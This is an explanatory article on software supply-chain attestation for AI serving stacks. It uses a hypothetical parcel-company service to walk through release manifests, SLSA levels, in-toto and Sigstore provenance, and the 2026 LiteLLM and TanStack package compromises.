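# Software supply-chain attestation for AI serving stacks

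## What is in an AI serving stack, and what would bind it to an audited release?

Software supply-chain attestation is the practice of attaching signed statements to software so that recipients can check where it came from and who vouches for it. It was first used for ordinary packages and container images, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. It is relevant to AI audits because a language-model service can change after an auditor has spent weeks testing it. If the company running the service upgrades a library, edits a prompt or swaps in a smaller model, the audit report describes a system that is no longer in use. Customers see only the service's answers, which may not reveal the change.

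### One request, layer by layer

Harbour is a hypothetical service that answers customers' questions for a parcel company. Its five programs are a gateway, an input guard, an orchestrator, an inference server and an output guard. A customer types a question about a late parcel.

The gateway receives the question, checks the customer's credentials and picks a machine to handle it. The input guard is a guardrail service, a separate program (often itself a model) that screens prompts or outputs. It scores the question and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise, the orchestrator combines the question with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and any documents it has looked up. The orchestrator also sets sampling parameters such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

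The inference server does most of the computation. A chat template combines the instructions and the question into one string, in the format used in the model's training, and the tokenizer splits that string into numbered pieces. An inference engine holds the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and computes the answer piece by piece. It calls GPU libraries such as NVIDIA's CUDA, which call the driver on the host machine. The output guard may then block the answer, rewrite it or have the model try again, so the customer may read something quite different from what the model wrote.

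Everything that takes part in answering, settings included, makes up the serving stack.

| Layer | Who produces it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Open-source project or cloud vendor; the operator writes the routing rules | Program every few weeks or months, rules any day |
| Guards | Vendor, model developer or operator; the operator sets the thresholds | Models a few times a year, thresholds any day |
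| Orchestrator | The operator, usually on top of open-source frameworks | With every deployment |
| System prompt | The operator | Any day |
| Inference engine | Open-source project, or the operator's own engineers | Every two weeks, in vLLM's case |
| Weights, tokenizer, chat template | The model developer, sometimes with fine-tuning by the operator | Every few months, with small fixes in between |
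| Engine settings | The operator | Any day |
| GPU libraries | The chip maker | Several times a year |
| GPU driver | The chip maker; whoever runs the host installs it | Several times a year, on the host's schedule |

Most of these paces are rules of thumb, but there are figures for vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, reports that the project merged 1,918 code changes in June 2026, about 64 a day, and has published a release every two weeks since November 2025. An audit that takes a month is therefore about two releases behind when it ends. Each release comes as 7 Python packages and 11 container images for different chips and CUDA versions, so a version number alone does not identify the exact bytes.

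A serving stack can change without anyone intending it. Before the vLLM project pinned all its dependencies, a test could pass on Monday and crash on Wednesday with no relevant change to the code. In one case, the test crashed because the build had picked up a new version of the FlashInfer library.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) studies KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes, the software that many operators use to start and supervise containers. KServe deployments usually keep the weights out of the container image because the weights are huge, come from other teams and change on a different schedule. A helper program downloads them at start-up, so checking the image does not verify the weights.

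The small files beside the weights matter too. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a manipulated tokenizer can alter how dangerous strings are split into tokens, and that an adapter (a small set of extra weights) can change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights. Configuration can also change behaviour without any new model file. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a routing rule at the gateway can send production traffic to another model version, and that two engines can get different numerical results from the same weights.

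That paper is also the source of the rounder figures in a Business Today opinion article, which credits only GitHub. The article puts a typical production AI stack at around 50 open-source projects, 5,000 direct dependencies, 12,000 packages in all and 400 million lines of code. The paper counted 48 projects, 4,664 direct dependencies, 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines, and the two texts end with almost the same sentence. The 48 projects themselves contain 82.6 million of those lines, and package managers pull in the other 309 million.

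The figure is accurate for a serving stack only to an order of magnitude. It covers data collection and training as well as serving, and it leaves out the GPU driver, which loads at run time and which no package manager lists.

### Digests, signatures, attestations and logs

A **digest** is a short fingerprint of a file, which a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 computes. The function turns an input of any length into 256 bits, and a change of one character gives an unrelated result: the digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, that of "Hello" 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 digest. With the older MD5 function people can, and SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes the attack that follows, in which someone crafts a malicious file with the MD5 digest of a harmless one and swaps the two. (SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software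 Artifacts, is an industry specification for protecting software against tampering.)

A **digital signature** ties a digest to a key. The signer combines the digest with a private key that only they should have, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If Harbour's release engineer signs the gateway image and somebody later alters one byte, the check fails. But a thief who steals the engineer's private key can sign anything, and it will pass the check. A bare signature also doesn't show whether the signer built the image, tested it, or merely had the key.

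A **build attestation** is a signed statement about a software artifact, most often in a format called in-toto. Harbour's build service might issue one stating that the gateway image with digest 41c7e09a was built from a certain revision of the gateway's source code, using the official release script. A build attestation that records the source, builder and parameters is called provenance.

In **hardware attestation**, a processor takes a measurement, which is a digest of the software loaded on it, and signs a report of it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A verifier compares the measurement with the reference value it expects. If the auditor expects a measurement beginning e52a from Harbour's inference server and the report contains one beginning 77c0, the machine started something other than the expected software.

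A **transparency log** is a public, append-only record that lets outsiders detect whether an entry has been removed or changed. Each new entry feeds into a digest of the whole log, so anyone who saved an earlier digest can demand proof that the current log only adds to the earlier one. If verifiers accept only signatures that appear in the log, the thief with the stolen key has to publish the signature on a bad Harbour image there. Harbour's engineers can then find it by checking the log for entries that none of them made.

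### A release manifest for Harbour

The audited release is the exact set of files and settings that an auditor examined. "Exact" rules out most of the names that people use for models. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* gives the example of quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory: the result often goes on bearing the name of the original model while computing different numbers. A release manifest avoids the trouble by listing digests. Here is one for Harbour, with invented names and with invented digests cut to eight characters:

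```
release: harbour-audited-1

gateway/image                  41c7e09a
gateway/routing-rules          b83d1f52
input-guard/image              0e96a7d4
input-guard/weights            c25f380b
input-guard/threshold          9a1be6c3
orchestrator/image             5d70f2e8
orchestrator/system-prompt     e4083b91
orchestrator/sampling          27cad56f
inference/image                8f12b4a0
inference/weights              d6e95c37
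inference/tokenizer            13a8f07e
inference/chat-template        f0b72d49
inference/engine-settings      6c3e91d5
host/gpu-driver                a95d04f8
output-guard/image             72e1c8b6
output-guard/weights           3bf4609d
output-guard/rules             c80a57e2

digest of everything above:    7d20c4ee
```

The last line is the digest of the manifest itself, so an auditor can cover all seventeen entries by signing that one value. If an engineer changes one word of the system prompt, the prompt's digest changes, which changes the manifest's text, and the manifest's digest is then no longer 7d20c4ee. The entry for the weights works the same way, because a model is usually a directory of many files and its digest is computed from a list of the files' digests.

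The scheme has two weaknesses. Everyone must write the manifest in the same order and format, or two accurate copies will have different digests. More seriously, it protects only what someone listed. The Business Today article describes a system that flags suspicious nodules in lung scans, where a one-line threshold file determines which patients a radiologist looks at first. If Harbour's auditor had left out the line for the input guard's threshold, the operator could have set the guard to let everything through, and the manifest would still have matched.

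### Where the chain can break

A manifest is only a list. Five links connect the code that people reviewed to the answer that a customer receives: source to build, build to file, file to approved release, approved release to started process, and started process to behaviour. Any one of them can fail while the other four hold.

The link from source to build fails when the builder produces something other than the reviewed code. SLSA lists two well-known cases. An attacker published a version of The Great Suspender, a browser extension, that did not come from its purported source. At SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, attackers planted an implant in the build platform that added malicious behaviour during each build.

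At Codecov, which sells a code-testing service, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage bucket from which users downloaded directly. The attacker did not tamper with the build, but provenance would have exposed the malicious file because it had not come from the expected build.

An attacker can break the link between a file and its approved release without forging anything. Kliukovkin describes a verifier that checks only whether the right party signed a model. An attacker who controls the storage can get past this check by substituting an older model that the same party signed. For Harbour, the older model could be last year's weights, with a flaw that the developer has since fixed. An attacker could also edit the list of what counts as approved, which is why SLSA's threat list recommends that two people review any change to a verifier's recorded expectations.

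The cluster must also start the complete release, including the model weights. Many clusters use admission control, a check that runs before a container may start. In KServe's usual arrangement, the weights are downloaded after that check from an address in a storage bucket or on a model hub, and the address can point to a different file by the time the download begins. Kliukovkin proposes computing the digest during the download. In his tests, this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time of a 140-gigabyte model, so the added time is a poor reason to skip it. The KServe community was still reviewing his proposal when he described it.

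The last issue is behaviour, which can differ even if all seventeen digests match. Luu notes that a vLLM change that works on one type of GPU may shift a model's outputs on another, and that accuracy faults are easy to miss because the server still returns a valid response, but with a wrong answer. Harbour's manifest doesn't record the GPU type, so an auditor who tested the service on one type has learned less about how the same files behave on another than the matching digests suggest.

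SLSA's levels cover the first two links, and the links nearer the customer need other tools. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added source control requirements to the existing build requirements. Work on the build environment and dependencies was to follow.

### Who attacks, and who checks

Which tools they need depends on the adversary. An outside attacker, like the one at Codecov, has no legitimate access and wants to make a change the operator won't notice. A careless operator doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but may edit the system prompt or pick up a newer library in a rebuild without telling the auditor. A dishonest operator intends to pass off a different system as the audited one.

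The third case occurs in practice. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested "shadow" APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known commercial models, and found substitution widespread among the endpoints it audited. One endpoint that claimed to be GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Unofficial resellers are a poor guide to how established providers behave, but anyone who sells answers by model name has the same incentive to substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with a subtler version, in which the provider sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, so no single response reveals the substitution.

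The people who might catch any of this see different amounts of the stack. The operator sees everything, and SLSA calls in-house use the easiest case because no trust has to cross between organisations. The customer sees only the output text. *API-TAIL* tests whether the claimed model wrote that text by taking one response to each of 200 prompts and scoring how improbable each would be under that model, for less than 0.16 dollars in API charges and a few minutes of GPU time. But the scoring needs a copy of the claimed model, so the test doesn't work on models whose weights the provider keeps private. It also doesn't check whether the audited guards screened the text. An auditor sees the whole stack for a few weeks and then depends on evidence the operator sends. A regulator may arrive a year later, after something has gone wrong, and needs records it can verify without the operator's help.

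Most supply-chain tools assume that the operator wants the check to succeed. Kliukovkin's design explicitly trusts the service's specification, the cluster's policy, the control plane and the machine itself, and distrusts the storage and the network. SLSA likewise does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, and it offers no solution to malicious producers of closed-source software. These assumptions are sensible when defending against outsiders. The tools also help somewhat against carelessness, because automatic checks don't depend on someone remembering to run them.

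Signatures and admission rules don't protect against a dishonest operator. Harbour's operator holds the signing keys and writes the admission rules, so it can sign a cheaper model, delete the rule that would have blocked it, or show the auditor a machine that matches the manifest while the gateway sends customers to another. Every signature would still verify. To catch this, a verifier needs a signature that the operator cannot make, such as the auditor's own on 7d20c4ee, and a report on the running machine signed with a key that the operator does not hold, which hardware attestation offers. A public log also helps, because it makes it hard to show the auditor one record and customers another. The verifier also needs a way to tie each answer to the machine that produced the report. Otherwise, the operator could pass every inspection with a machine that serves no customers.

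## What do SLSA provenance, in-toto attestations and Sigstore signatures prove?

Signed build records link a file in a registry, the online store from which clusters download container images, to a revision in a source repository. An outsider can use a good record to check which build platform made an image and which revision it started from. The record is not evidence that the code was good or that any machine runs the image. The example here is Harbour's inference image, with digest 8f12b4a0.

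Harbour's engineers keep the code for this image in the GitHub repository harbour/inference. The auditor read revision 3e9d51c7, an identifier that Git computes from the revision's files and history. When an engineer tags this revision v4.2, GitHub's build service, GitHub Actions, runs a script called a workflow on a fresh machine. The machine downloads the revision, a base image with the CUDA libraries, and a ready-made vLLM package, and combines them into the image. A step in the workflow then writes the provenance, signs it and stores it beside the image. Before a cluster uses the image, a verifier compares the provenance with values that the auditor wrote down in advance.

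### The layers of the record

The innermost layer of a build attestation is the predicate, which holds the claim. In-toto, an open-source project, wraps the predicate in a statement that lists the files the claim is about, then wraps the statement in an envelope that carries the signature. Sigstore, a signing project, adds a bundle with the material a verifier needs to check the signature. (In-toto also uses the word "bundle", but for a group of several build attestations.) The format isn't specific to containers. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) wraps the digests of machine-learning models and datasets in the same layers.

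The bundle for Harbour's image below uses invented values and follows the skeleton in StellaOps' *Sigstore Bundle Format*. Ellipses mark shortened text, and the comments after double slashes are only for the reader.

```
{
  "mediaType": "application/vnd.dev.sigstore.bundle.v0.3+json",
  "verificationMaterial": {
    "certificate": { … },            // who signed
    "tlogEntries": [ … ]             // when, according to the public log
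  },
  "dsseEnvelope": {
    "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
    "payload": "eyJfdHlwZSI6…",      // the statement, encoded as text
    "signatures": [ { "sig": "MEUCIQ…" } ]
  }
}
```

Decoding the payload gives the statement, with the predicate inside it:

```
{
  "_type": "…/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [ {                     // the file the claim is about
    "name": "harbour/inference",
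    "digest": { "sha256": "8f12b4a0…" }
  } ],
  "predicateType": "…/provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "…/workflow/v1",  // how to read the parameters
      "externalParameters": {        // what the user chose
        "repository": "harbour/inference",
        "ref": "refs/tags/v4.2",
        "workflow": "release.yml"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [      // what the build fetched
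        { "uri": "git+…/harbour/inference@refs/tags/v4.2",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "3e9d51c7…" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "…/github-hosted" }
    }
  }
}
```

Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a verifier matches a statement to a file purely by digest. The name is optional, so naming a malicious image harbour/inference doesn't help an attacker. A subject can list digests from several algorithms, and a single match is enough. If Harbour's build also recorded an MD5 digest and the verifier accepted MD5, a file crafted to match that digest could pass even with the wrong SHA-256 digest. The specification leaves the producer and consumer to agree on which algorithms to accept, and a verifier is safer accepting only strong ones.

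The envelope uses the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) format. DevGuard, which makes software-security tools, compares it to an envelope around a letter, because the outer layer handles the cryptography whatever the contents. The signer signs the text "DSSEv1", followed by the payload type's length, the type, the payload's length, and the payload's exact bytes. Because the signature covers exact bytes, two parties don't have to agree on how to order the fields. Needing that agreement was one of the weaknesses of Harbour's plain release manifest. Because the signature also covers the type, an attacker can't relabel the payload as another kind of document and keep the signature valid.

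### Which fields the user can influence

The predicate above follows SLSA's recommended provenance format. Different parties control its fields, so a verifier should trust some fields more than others.

| Field | Who sets it | What the verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Often the user's own build steps | Compares it with the digest of the actual image |
| `buildType` | The build platform | Compares it with the expected type |
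| `externalParameters` | The user who starts the build | Compares every value and rejects unknown fields |
| `internalParameters` | The build platform | Nothing; useful for debugging or repeating the build |
| `resolvedDependencies` | The build platform, as far as it can tell | Optional further checks |
| `builder.id` | The build platform | Looks it up in a list of trusted builders |

An attacker who can start a build but can't edit the source would try to tamper with the build through its external parameters. Suppose Harbour's workflow had a free-text box for extra compiler flags. Anyone allowed to start a build could then change the image without touching the repository, and the verifier would need a rule for every possible flag. SLSA advises keeping such options in a file next to the source code, so that checking the revision also covers them. It also warns against build types that record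 a list of commands as a parameter, because the commands change with every build and nobody can say in advance what they should be.

The list of resolved dependencies is the least reliable part of the provenance, though it looks like the most useful part for an auditor. SLSA requires only a best effort to make the list complete, even at its highest build level. The list can miss changes like the new FlashInfer version that a build picked up, which crashed a vLLM test. If Harbour's script installs whichever version is newest that day, the provenance may record the script's revision but omit the library.

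### Signing without a stored key

Ordinary signing depends on a private key that somebody must protect for years. Sigstore, which the Open Source Security Foundation backs, replaces that key with one that exists for a single signature and an identity that a third party vouches for. Sigstore's *Overview* calls this keyless signing, although it still uses a key. For Harbour's image, it works as follows.

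1. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token, a short message that GitHub signs. It records which repository and workflow file are running, and for which branch or tag. The token follows OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons.
2. Cosign, Sigstore's signing program, creates a private and a public key in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
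3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity and to GitHub as the issuer. The certificate expires after ten minutes, and Fulcio publishes it in a log of all the certificates it has issued.
4. Cosign signs the envelope with the private key and discards the key.
5. Cosign sends the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor returns an entry with a signed time, and Cosign packs the entry, the certificate and the envelope into the bundle.

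The certificate has expired by the time a cluster downloads the image, so the verifier uses the time recorded in Rekor to check that the image was signed during the ten minutes the certificate was valid.

Harbour has no key in its files to steal, so an attacker would want its identity instead. Sigstore's *Security model* says that Fulcio may issue a certificate to whoever has taken over an account or an identity provider. Clients refuse certificates missing from the public log, so the theft leaves a trace there. But Fulcio doesn't monitor the log on anyone's behalf, and if no third party monitors the logs, misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor may go unnoticed too. Sigstore's *Overview* of keyless signing goes too far in saying that an entry in Rekor means the signer will be monitoring the log, since the entry only makes monitoring possible.

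For an auditor who doubts the operator, keyless signing is a modest improvement over a signing key that the operator holds. Harbour can't obtain a certificate for somebody else's repository, and the auditor can search the log for signatures under Harbour's identity that Harbour didn't disclose. But Harbour controls its own repository, so it can edit the workflow and still get a valid signature on the result.

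### What the SLSA levels require

How much to trust provenance depends on the platform that generated it. SLSA grades this with its Build track, and the Source track, added in version 1.2, covers the code that goes into the build. The table summarizes SLSA's *Build* basics and *Source* requirements.

| Level | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A consistent build process, and provenance that may be unsigned or incomplete | Catches honest mistakes, such as a release from a revision that isn't in the repository |
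| Build L2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the provenance itself | Catches tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | A hosted platform that stops builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the user's build steps | Makes tampering during the build very hard |
| Source L1 | A version control system | Gives each revision a definite identity |
| Source L2 | A branch history that nobody can rewrite, and source provenance for each new revision | Shows who changed what, and when |
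| Source L3 | Continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules on protected branches | Shows that the rules applied to every change |
| Source L4 | Agreement of two trusted people to each change | Makes it hard for one insider to slip in malicious code |

Moving from Build L2 to Build L3 matters a good deal for an image like Harbour's, whose build installs many Python packages, some of which run code as they install. SLSA says that forging provenance at L2 takes a deliberate attack but may still be easy. A malicious package might read the signing secret during the build and sign a false record. At L3 the package can't reach the secret, but it can still alter the image during the build, and the provenance will then be an accurate record of a bad build. Build L3 also doesn't cover a malicious insider at the platform, so Harbour's auditor is trusting GitHub's staff and systems when they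 accept GitHub-hosted builds.

Under level 4 of SLSA's Source track, an organisation may give a trusted robot a standing exemption from two-person review. SLSA's example is Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency upgrades. If Harbour used the exemption, a new vLLM version could enter the "two-person reviewed" branch without any human looking at it. The Source levels apply only from the revision at which an organisation turned on the controls.

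The Source track is newer and less developed. SLSA lets each hosting system choose its own format for source provenance, so a verifier can't yet expect the same record everywhere. Consumers learn the level from a verification summary attestation, a signed record of a check that someone else made. The specification's list of permitted values for the level stops at 3, although the track goes up to 4.

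SLSA's Build and Source tracks are separate. An image can be at Build L3 even if it comes from a repository where one person pushes changes without review. An image's SLSA level also doesn't apply to the packages inside it.

### What the verifier must know beforehand

According to SLSA's *Build* guidance on verifying artifacts, provenance does nothing unless somebody inspects it. Inspecting it means comparing it with expected values, so the auditor of Harbour's image lists those values.

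```
Sigstore instance    the public one
issuer               GitHub Actions
signer identity      harbour/inference, release.yml, tag v4.2
builder              GitHub-hosted machine, trusted up to Build L2
source repository    harbour/inference
build type           GitHub Actions workflow, version 1
parameters           tag v4.2, release.yml, nothing else
image digest         8f12b4a0
```

Sigstore recommends deciding which instance, identity provider and identity to accept before checking any bundle. The instance matters because anyone can run a copy of Sigstore. If Harbour ran its own and the auditor accepted it, Harbour could issue itself certificates in any name. For the same reason, the verifier must get Sigstore's root keys from somewhere other than the server it is checking. Cosign gets them through The Update Framework, a set of rules for distributing keys and updates securely. Five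 keyholders at different companies and universities look after the root.

The issuer alone proves very little, since anybody can open a GitHub account and sign things from it. The identity has to be specific too, and how specific depends on what the user wants to verify. In Sigstore's worked example, a user checks a Java library called ristretto with a pattern that accepts any workflow in the project's repository. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to know that the file came from the project, but an auditor needs more. NVIDIA's *supply chain verification* guide warns that a pattern matching every release tag proves only that some release workflow signed the file, and tells users to name the exact release. With a pattern that matches every tag, last year's Harbour image would pass.

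One image name can point to an index that lists a separate image for each processor type. The index and the images all have different digests, which a careless auditor could confuse. The NVIDIA guide avoids this by using separate digest lookups for x86 and Arm processors. Harbour's release manifest should likewise state whether 8f12b4a0 is the digest of the index or of the image that runs.

Whoever writes the expected values decides what passes verification. SLSA allows the software's producer to supply them, or a verifier to accept the first version it sees and raise an alert if later provenance differs. Neither method is much use against a dishonest operator, who could supply convenient values or make sure the first version was already the wrong one. The auditor should record the values during the audit and keep them where the operator can't edit them.

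### One check that passes and three that fail

The verifier downloads Harbour's image and its bundle. The certificate traces back to Sigstore's root, Rekor's entry shows that the signing took place within the ten-minute window, and the envelope's signature matches the public key in the certificate. The certificate has the expected issuer and identity. The verifier then computes the image's digest, gets 8f12b4a0, and finds the same value in the statement. The image passes because the builder is also on the trusted list, the build type and repository match the expected values, and there are no parameters the auditor didn't expect.

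Now suppose an engineer connects the office server to GitHub and runs the workflow there to speed up builds. The revision and workflow are still right, and GitHub still issues a token, but the builder is now a self-hosted machine, which isn't on the auditor's list. SLSA's procedure treats an unknown builder's output as Build L1 rather than rejecting it. The image therefore fails only because the auditor demanded L2, and a verifier that checked only that signed provenance existed would have accepted it. A dishonest engineer could also write "GitHub-hosted" into the predicate, since they control the machine that produces it. A careful verifier instead reads the machine type from the certificate, where Fulcio copied it from GitHub's token.

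A build from the wrong repository is harder to spot by eye. Suppose an attacker copies harbour/inference to an account called harb0ur, adds a line that sends customers' prompts to a server abroad, and runs the same release workflow on GitHub's machines. The resulting bundle is genuine because GitHub built the image, Fulcio certified the workflow, and the provenance accurately names the attacker's repository. A verifier can detect the attack only by comparing that name, harb0ur/inference, with the expected harbour/inference. If it only checks for a valid signature from GitHub Actions, it will accept the bundle.

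In the simplest case, someone with access to the registry replaces the image and leaves the bundle alone. The new image has digest c19b7e02, but the statement lists 8f12b4a0, so the check fails. If the attacker edits the statement to match, the envelope's signature no longer verifies. If they sign the edited statement themselves, the signature is valid but the signer's identity is wrong. To pass verification, they would have to take over Harbour's account or its workflow.

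### What a passed check leaves open

A build platform will compile malicious code. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with repository access pushed a change that redirected money to himself. At PHP, the programming-language project, an attacker broke into the source server and inserted two malicious commits. Provenance for a build of either would have been accurate. SLSA lists both cases as examples and suggests two-person review for SushiSwap and better protection of the source server for PHP, both of which fall under its Source track. It also states that it does not assess whether developers follow secure coding practices. In 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid provenance, as the next section describes.

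Dependencies leave a similar gap. The event-stream attacker took control of an innocuous package that many others relied on and published a malicious binary with no matching change to its source code. A check on Harbour's image alone would miss a package like that, because the image really would have been built from harbour/inference. SLSA suggests checking each dependency's provenance in turn, but notes that the verifier has to stop somewhere, since every compiler was itself built by another compiler.

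Signed images can also contain ordinary vulnerabilities. Rancher, the container-software business of the Linux company SUSE, marks its vLLM image as signed in the *vllm-openai:0.13.0-5.3* listing. The same page lists a critical vulnerability in the included vLLM version, fixed in 0.14.1, and several high-severity ones in other packages. The signature shows that SUSE released those bytes, but people can still find flaws in them after signing.

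Provenance also does not record whether anyone deployed the image. Even if Harbour runs 8f12b4a0, the provenance covers only one of the seventeen lines in the release manifest.

Customers can check less than the auditor can. Harbour's repository is private, so a customer who reads 3e9d51c7 in the provenance can't look at the code behind it. For vendor software, SLSA says the question is how far to trust the vendor's claims, and it suggests asking for third-party certification.

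### Who signs serving software

npm, PyPI, Maven Central, Homebrew and RubyGems all use Sigstore for build attestations, according to Sigstore. A Python serving engine can publish provenance on PyPI, the main index for Python packages, if its maintainers set it up, but a registry that supports provenance can still hold many packages that have none.

In the serving stack itself, plain signatures are easier to find than provenance. NVIDIA says in its undated guide for enterprise customers that it signs all the container images it publishes in its NGC catalogue. That should include the release container for its inference engine, TensorRT-LLM. NVIDIA signs with a long-lived key, and these signatures show that an image comes from NVIDIA but not which source revision or build produced it. The documentation of AICR, an NVIDIA toolkit for setting up GPU clusters, lists several images that have key-based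 signatures but no keyless signatures or SLSA provenance. They include the GPU Operator, which installs GPU drivers on cluster machines. NVIDIA has filed requests with the teams responsible. AICR's own images ship with SLSA provenance, signed under the identity of their GitHub workflow.

Operators can buy provenance for vLLM from a company that rebuilds the engine. Chainguard, which sells hardened container images, says its images, including one for vLLM, meet SLSA Level 3 and come with provenance and an inventory of their contents. This is the vendor's own claim, and the provenance describes Chainguard's build. If Harbour's auditor tested the vLLM project's official image and the operator later switched to Chainguard's, the digests would differ even if both images contained the same vLLM version, and the release would no longer be the one audited.

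It is unclear whether vLLM and SGLang, a competing engine, sign their own images or publish provenance for them, or whether PyTorch does so for its wheels (Python's ready-to-install packages). PyTorch distributes many of its GPU builds through its own index, so finding provenance for its wheels on PyPI wouldn't show that those builds have it too. An auditor has to check the exact file in the manifest, even if other files from the same project have provenance. For a container image, the oras tool can list the bundles attached to a given digest.

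LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that sends requests to many models, has signed every image it publishes to GitHub's registry since version 1.83.0. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* notes that older images have no signature, so an auditor whose release manifest pinned an earlier version would have a digest but nothing from the project to check it against. LiteLLM signs with one fixed key. Its *Verify Docker Image Signature* notes recommend fetching the public key from a specific revision of the project's repository, because fetching it by release tag is safe only if nobody can move the tag.

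Some build systems also leave out the public log. Chains, the signing component of the open-source build system Tekton, has a setting that turns logging off. Tekton's *OCI Storage Encoding Format* explains that Cosign's default check then fails because it finds zero log entries where it needs one, and gives a flag that makes Cosign skip the log. Skipping the log is harmless inside one company that trusts its own key. If Harbour asked its auditor to use the flag, however, the auditor could no longer use the log to find out what else Harbour had signed with the same key.

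## How did malicious packages come to carry valid provenance in 2026?

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway to PyPI without going through the project's build pipeline, which a provenance check can in principle catch. On 11 May, attackers ran their code inside the release pipeline of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications, so the malicious packages had genuine provenance and would have passed the check. Datadog Security Labs attributes the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP, and *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) attributes the TanStack attack to the same group.

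### LiteLLM: an upload from outside the pipeline

LiteLLM built and tested its software on CircleCI, a hosted build service. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries. One step ran an unpinned version of Trivy, a security scanner. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and the company believes they used it to steal the credentials. The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and, by Integrity360's timeline, version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both versions contained code to steal passwords and keys from the machines that ran them, but that code was not in LiteLLM's repository.

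Accounts of the exposure window differ by almost a factor of four. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *25th March 2026*, reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI quarantined the packages. PyPI also received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, well after a 40-minute window would have closed. LiteLLM itself says that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC may be affected.

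LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its build pins its dependencies and doesn't use the compromised PyPI packages. But PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version rules that would have allowed the compromised release.

The container image was also spared partly by luck. The shared environment held credentials for the container registries, so the attackers may have been able to overwrite the image directly. Pinned dependencies would not have prevented that, although anyone who had recorded the image's digest would have noticed the change.

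### Would a provenance requirement have caught it?

LiteLLM probably published no provenance at the time. On PyPI, provenance usually comes with Trusted Publishers, where PyPI accepts a short-lived token from a known build workflow instead of a stored password. PyPI lists GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState as supported platforms, but LiteLLM was using CircleCI. Dholakia and Jaff also say the company was still working on Trusted Publishers and on a way for users to verify that a release came from LiteLLM.

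A customer who required provenance would therefore have had to reject every LiteLLM release. In practice, most would have made an exception for a gateway they needed, which would have let 1.82.7 through.

If LiteLLM had been publishing provenance, the requirement would have worked. A stolen PyPI password lets a thief upload a file, but not obtain a certificate in the name of LiteLLM's release workflow. Customers would still have had to enforce the rule themselves, as a later attack on Mistral, the French AI company, showed. Mistral's Python client normally reaches PyPI through Trusted Publishing. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), version 2.4.6 had no tag, commit or release run behind it and was uploaded outside the normal pipeline. PyPI still accepted it. Trusted Publishing is a safer way to upload packages, but adopting it doesn't necessarily stop PyPI from accepting uploads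 made the old way.

Provenance would also have been weaker protection if LiteLLM had generated it in that same shared environment, because the compromised scanner was running there and might have been able to steal the signing identity along with the passwords.

LiteLLM has since built a new release pipeline with isolated environments, which it used to release version 1.83.0 on 30 March. It also began signing its container images, and had adopted Trusted Publishers by the time PyPI wrote its report. The image signatures wouldn't have exposed the March upload, because the attackers uploaded Python packages.

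### TanStack: hostile code inside the pipeline

TanStack had a GitHub workflow that automatically ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the trust of the project's own repository. The attackers proposed a change whose code planted a malicious entry in the cache of downloaded packages that GitHub keeps between builds to save time. The release workflow later restored that cache, and the hostile code ran on the release machine. It stole the token GitHub issues to prove the workflow's identity and used it to publish directly to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

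OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists 84 malicious versions across 42 packages, all published within about six minutes. The attackers never modified the publishing workflow.

Kurmi reproduces the provenance of one compromised package. The provenance correctly lists the repository TanStack/router, the workflow release.yml on the main branch, and a GitHub-hosted machine. An auditor with a list of expected values like the one for Harbour's inference image would have found that the issuer, signer, builder and repository matched. Only a digest recorded before the attack would have failed to match.

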